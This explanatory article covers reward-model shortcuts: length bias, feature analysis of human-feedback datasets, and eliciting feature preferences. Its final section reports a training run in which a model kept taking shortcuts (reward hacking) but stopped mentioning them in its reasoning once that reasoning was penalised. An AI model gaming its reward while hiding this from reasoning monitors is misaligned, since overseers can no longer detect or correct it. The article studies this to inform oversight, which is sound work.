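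To test whether the model resists shortcuts, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Compared with clean training, training on this data lowered accuracy by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for the new one. They call this a test of sycophancy, but a stock opening isn't much like flattery. The result doesn't show whether the method would stop a reward model from favouring answers that agree with a user's mistake.

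It's also unclear why the split should keep shortcuts out of the score. If people consistently prefer longer answers, length helps to predict their choice. The extra network could then use length, so training would push information about length out of the part that network reads and into the part that produces the score. The limit on information may prevent this, but a developer shouldn't assume it will do so for every shortcut.

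### When a longer answer is better

A length penalty can go wrong because length is sometimes a sign of quality. Suppose a complete solution to a maths problem takes 120 words and deserves a score of 2.0, while a 60-word version leaves out a necessary step and deserves 1.5. With a penalty of 0.01 per word, the complete solution scores 0.8 and the incomplete one scores 0.9, so the penalty rewards leaving out the step.

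A reward model can also penalise length too much. When Yang and colleagues compared scores across preferred maths answers of different lengths, ordinary reward models gave clearly higher scores to the shorter ones. Their own model gave nearly the same average score at every length. That's a good result for these answers, since each was the better one of a pair, but it wouldn't be for a mixture of complete and incomplete answers.

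Length should therefore affect an answer's score only through what the extra words contribute. A developer can check this by editing an answer and comparing the scores of the two versions. Padding the answer with repetition shouldn't raise its score, and removing a necessary step should lower it, even though the answer is shorter.

Srivastava and colleagues' tied pairs only partly achieve this. The researchers note that making an answer clearer can also change its length, and the ties with unrelated questions teach the reward model not to reward the change in length by itself. But a model could learn to ignore length when neither answer is relevant and still prefer longer answers when both are. The researchers also tried ties between two answers to the same question, rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content but keep its own style. Training on these ties gave the best results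 on the rewording test, though the ties with unrelated questions did better on RewardBench than any other version. The developer might want both kinds of tie, although combining them wasn't best on either test.

### What human feedback already rewards

Before adding a penalty, a developer should find out which features the training data already rewards. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) do this without choosing candidate features in advance. They turn each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes data with a few active features at a time, then learns 32 typical ways in which the answers in a dataset differ. On average, about four of these apply to each pair.

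A language model reads examples of each difference and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length stays the same. Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 points |
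| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF, on helpful and harmless answers | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment, on people's values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

Different datasets can reward opposite features. LMArena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of a toxic answer, while HH-RLHF raters preferred the model to deflect unethical requests. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers commonly mix these datasets, so they may be rewarding and penalising the same feature at once.

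The numbers don't show why people chose as they did. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions, which may be why raters disfavoured it. Hostility to environmental concerns seems less likely, since 75% of those raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it.

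The method's features predict people's choices less well than a full reward model does, with an average AUC of 0.67 compared with 0.77, so the list misses some of what a reward model can learn. But it is specific enough to guide changes to the training data. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 of the LMArena pairs in which people had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the changed data chose the safe answer 46% of the time on a difficult test, up from 9%, where guessing would give 25%. Its other abilities didn't measurably change.

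Reversing those labels replaces the users' judgement with the researchers'. This is easy to defend when the preferred answer helps with a crime, but much harder for matters of taste. In Community Alignment, most people preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A single reward for bullet points would serve that minority badly. Movva and colleagues instead learned a separate weight on this feature for each person, which slightly improved predictions of people's choices. They did not personalise political features, because doing so could create echo chambers.

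### Letting people say which features matter

The developer could also ask people to explain each choice as they make it. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), Peng, Sun and colleagues had people compare two options and say which features mattered. The method treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice.

This assumption lets the computer create extra training data. Suppose each mushroom has two features, and someone prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) because of the first number, which measures poison. The second number is then irrelevant, so the computer can swap it between the two mushrooms and add a new pair in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1). With six features, of which the person mentions one, a single comparison can yield up to 31 new pairs.

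People can also compare the features one by one, for example by saying which mushroom has the better colour. The training loss combines both kinds of answer:

$$L = (1 - \beta)\,L_{\text{options}} + \beta\,L_{\text{features}}$$

Here β sets the weight of the feature comparisons, and 0.5 worked best. In simulations with mushrooms, the full method learned a person's preferences from fewer comparisons than ordinary training did. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. The method also worked in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 turned people's free-form descriptions into lists of relevant features.

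In a study with 36 people, those who described the important features in words didn't report significantly more frustration than those who only chose between mushrooms. People who had to compare every feature without describing what mattered found the task harder. But each group had only 12 people, and the researchers told them which preferences to apply. People may be less reliable when they describe their own reasons.

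The method's weakness is that a person may forget to mention a feature that mattered. Suppose a loan officer prefers one applicant to another because of income and existing debts, but mentions only income. If each application has six features, the method swaps debts in 16 of the 31 new pairs, and each of these teaches the model that debts are irrelevant. The officer could confirm the list of ignored features before the computer generates any pairs. Peng and colleagues add that swapping features is harder in free text, because changing how toxic an answer is, for example, means rewriting it.

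### Penalising the mention of a shortcut

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and training can penalise that reasoning as well as the answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

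Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training. If the number of shortcuts rose at the same rate, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a similar run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused it to mention them less often.

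This one small run shows that a model can stop mentioning a shortcut but keep using it. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in other models, or that penalising shortcuts themselves is a mistake. A model may also rely on a feature it never mentions, as with race and gender in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests. Developers should look for shortcuts in the work itself, for example by running a model's code on tests it hasn't seen, and penalise those they find. The written reasoning is more likely to remain useful as a warning if they leave it unpenalised.
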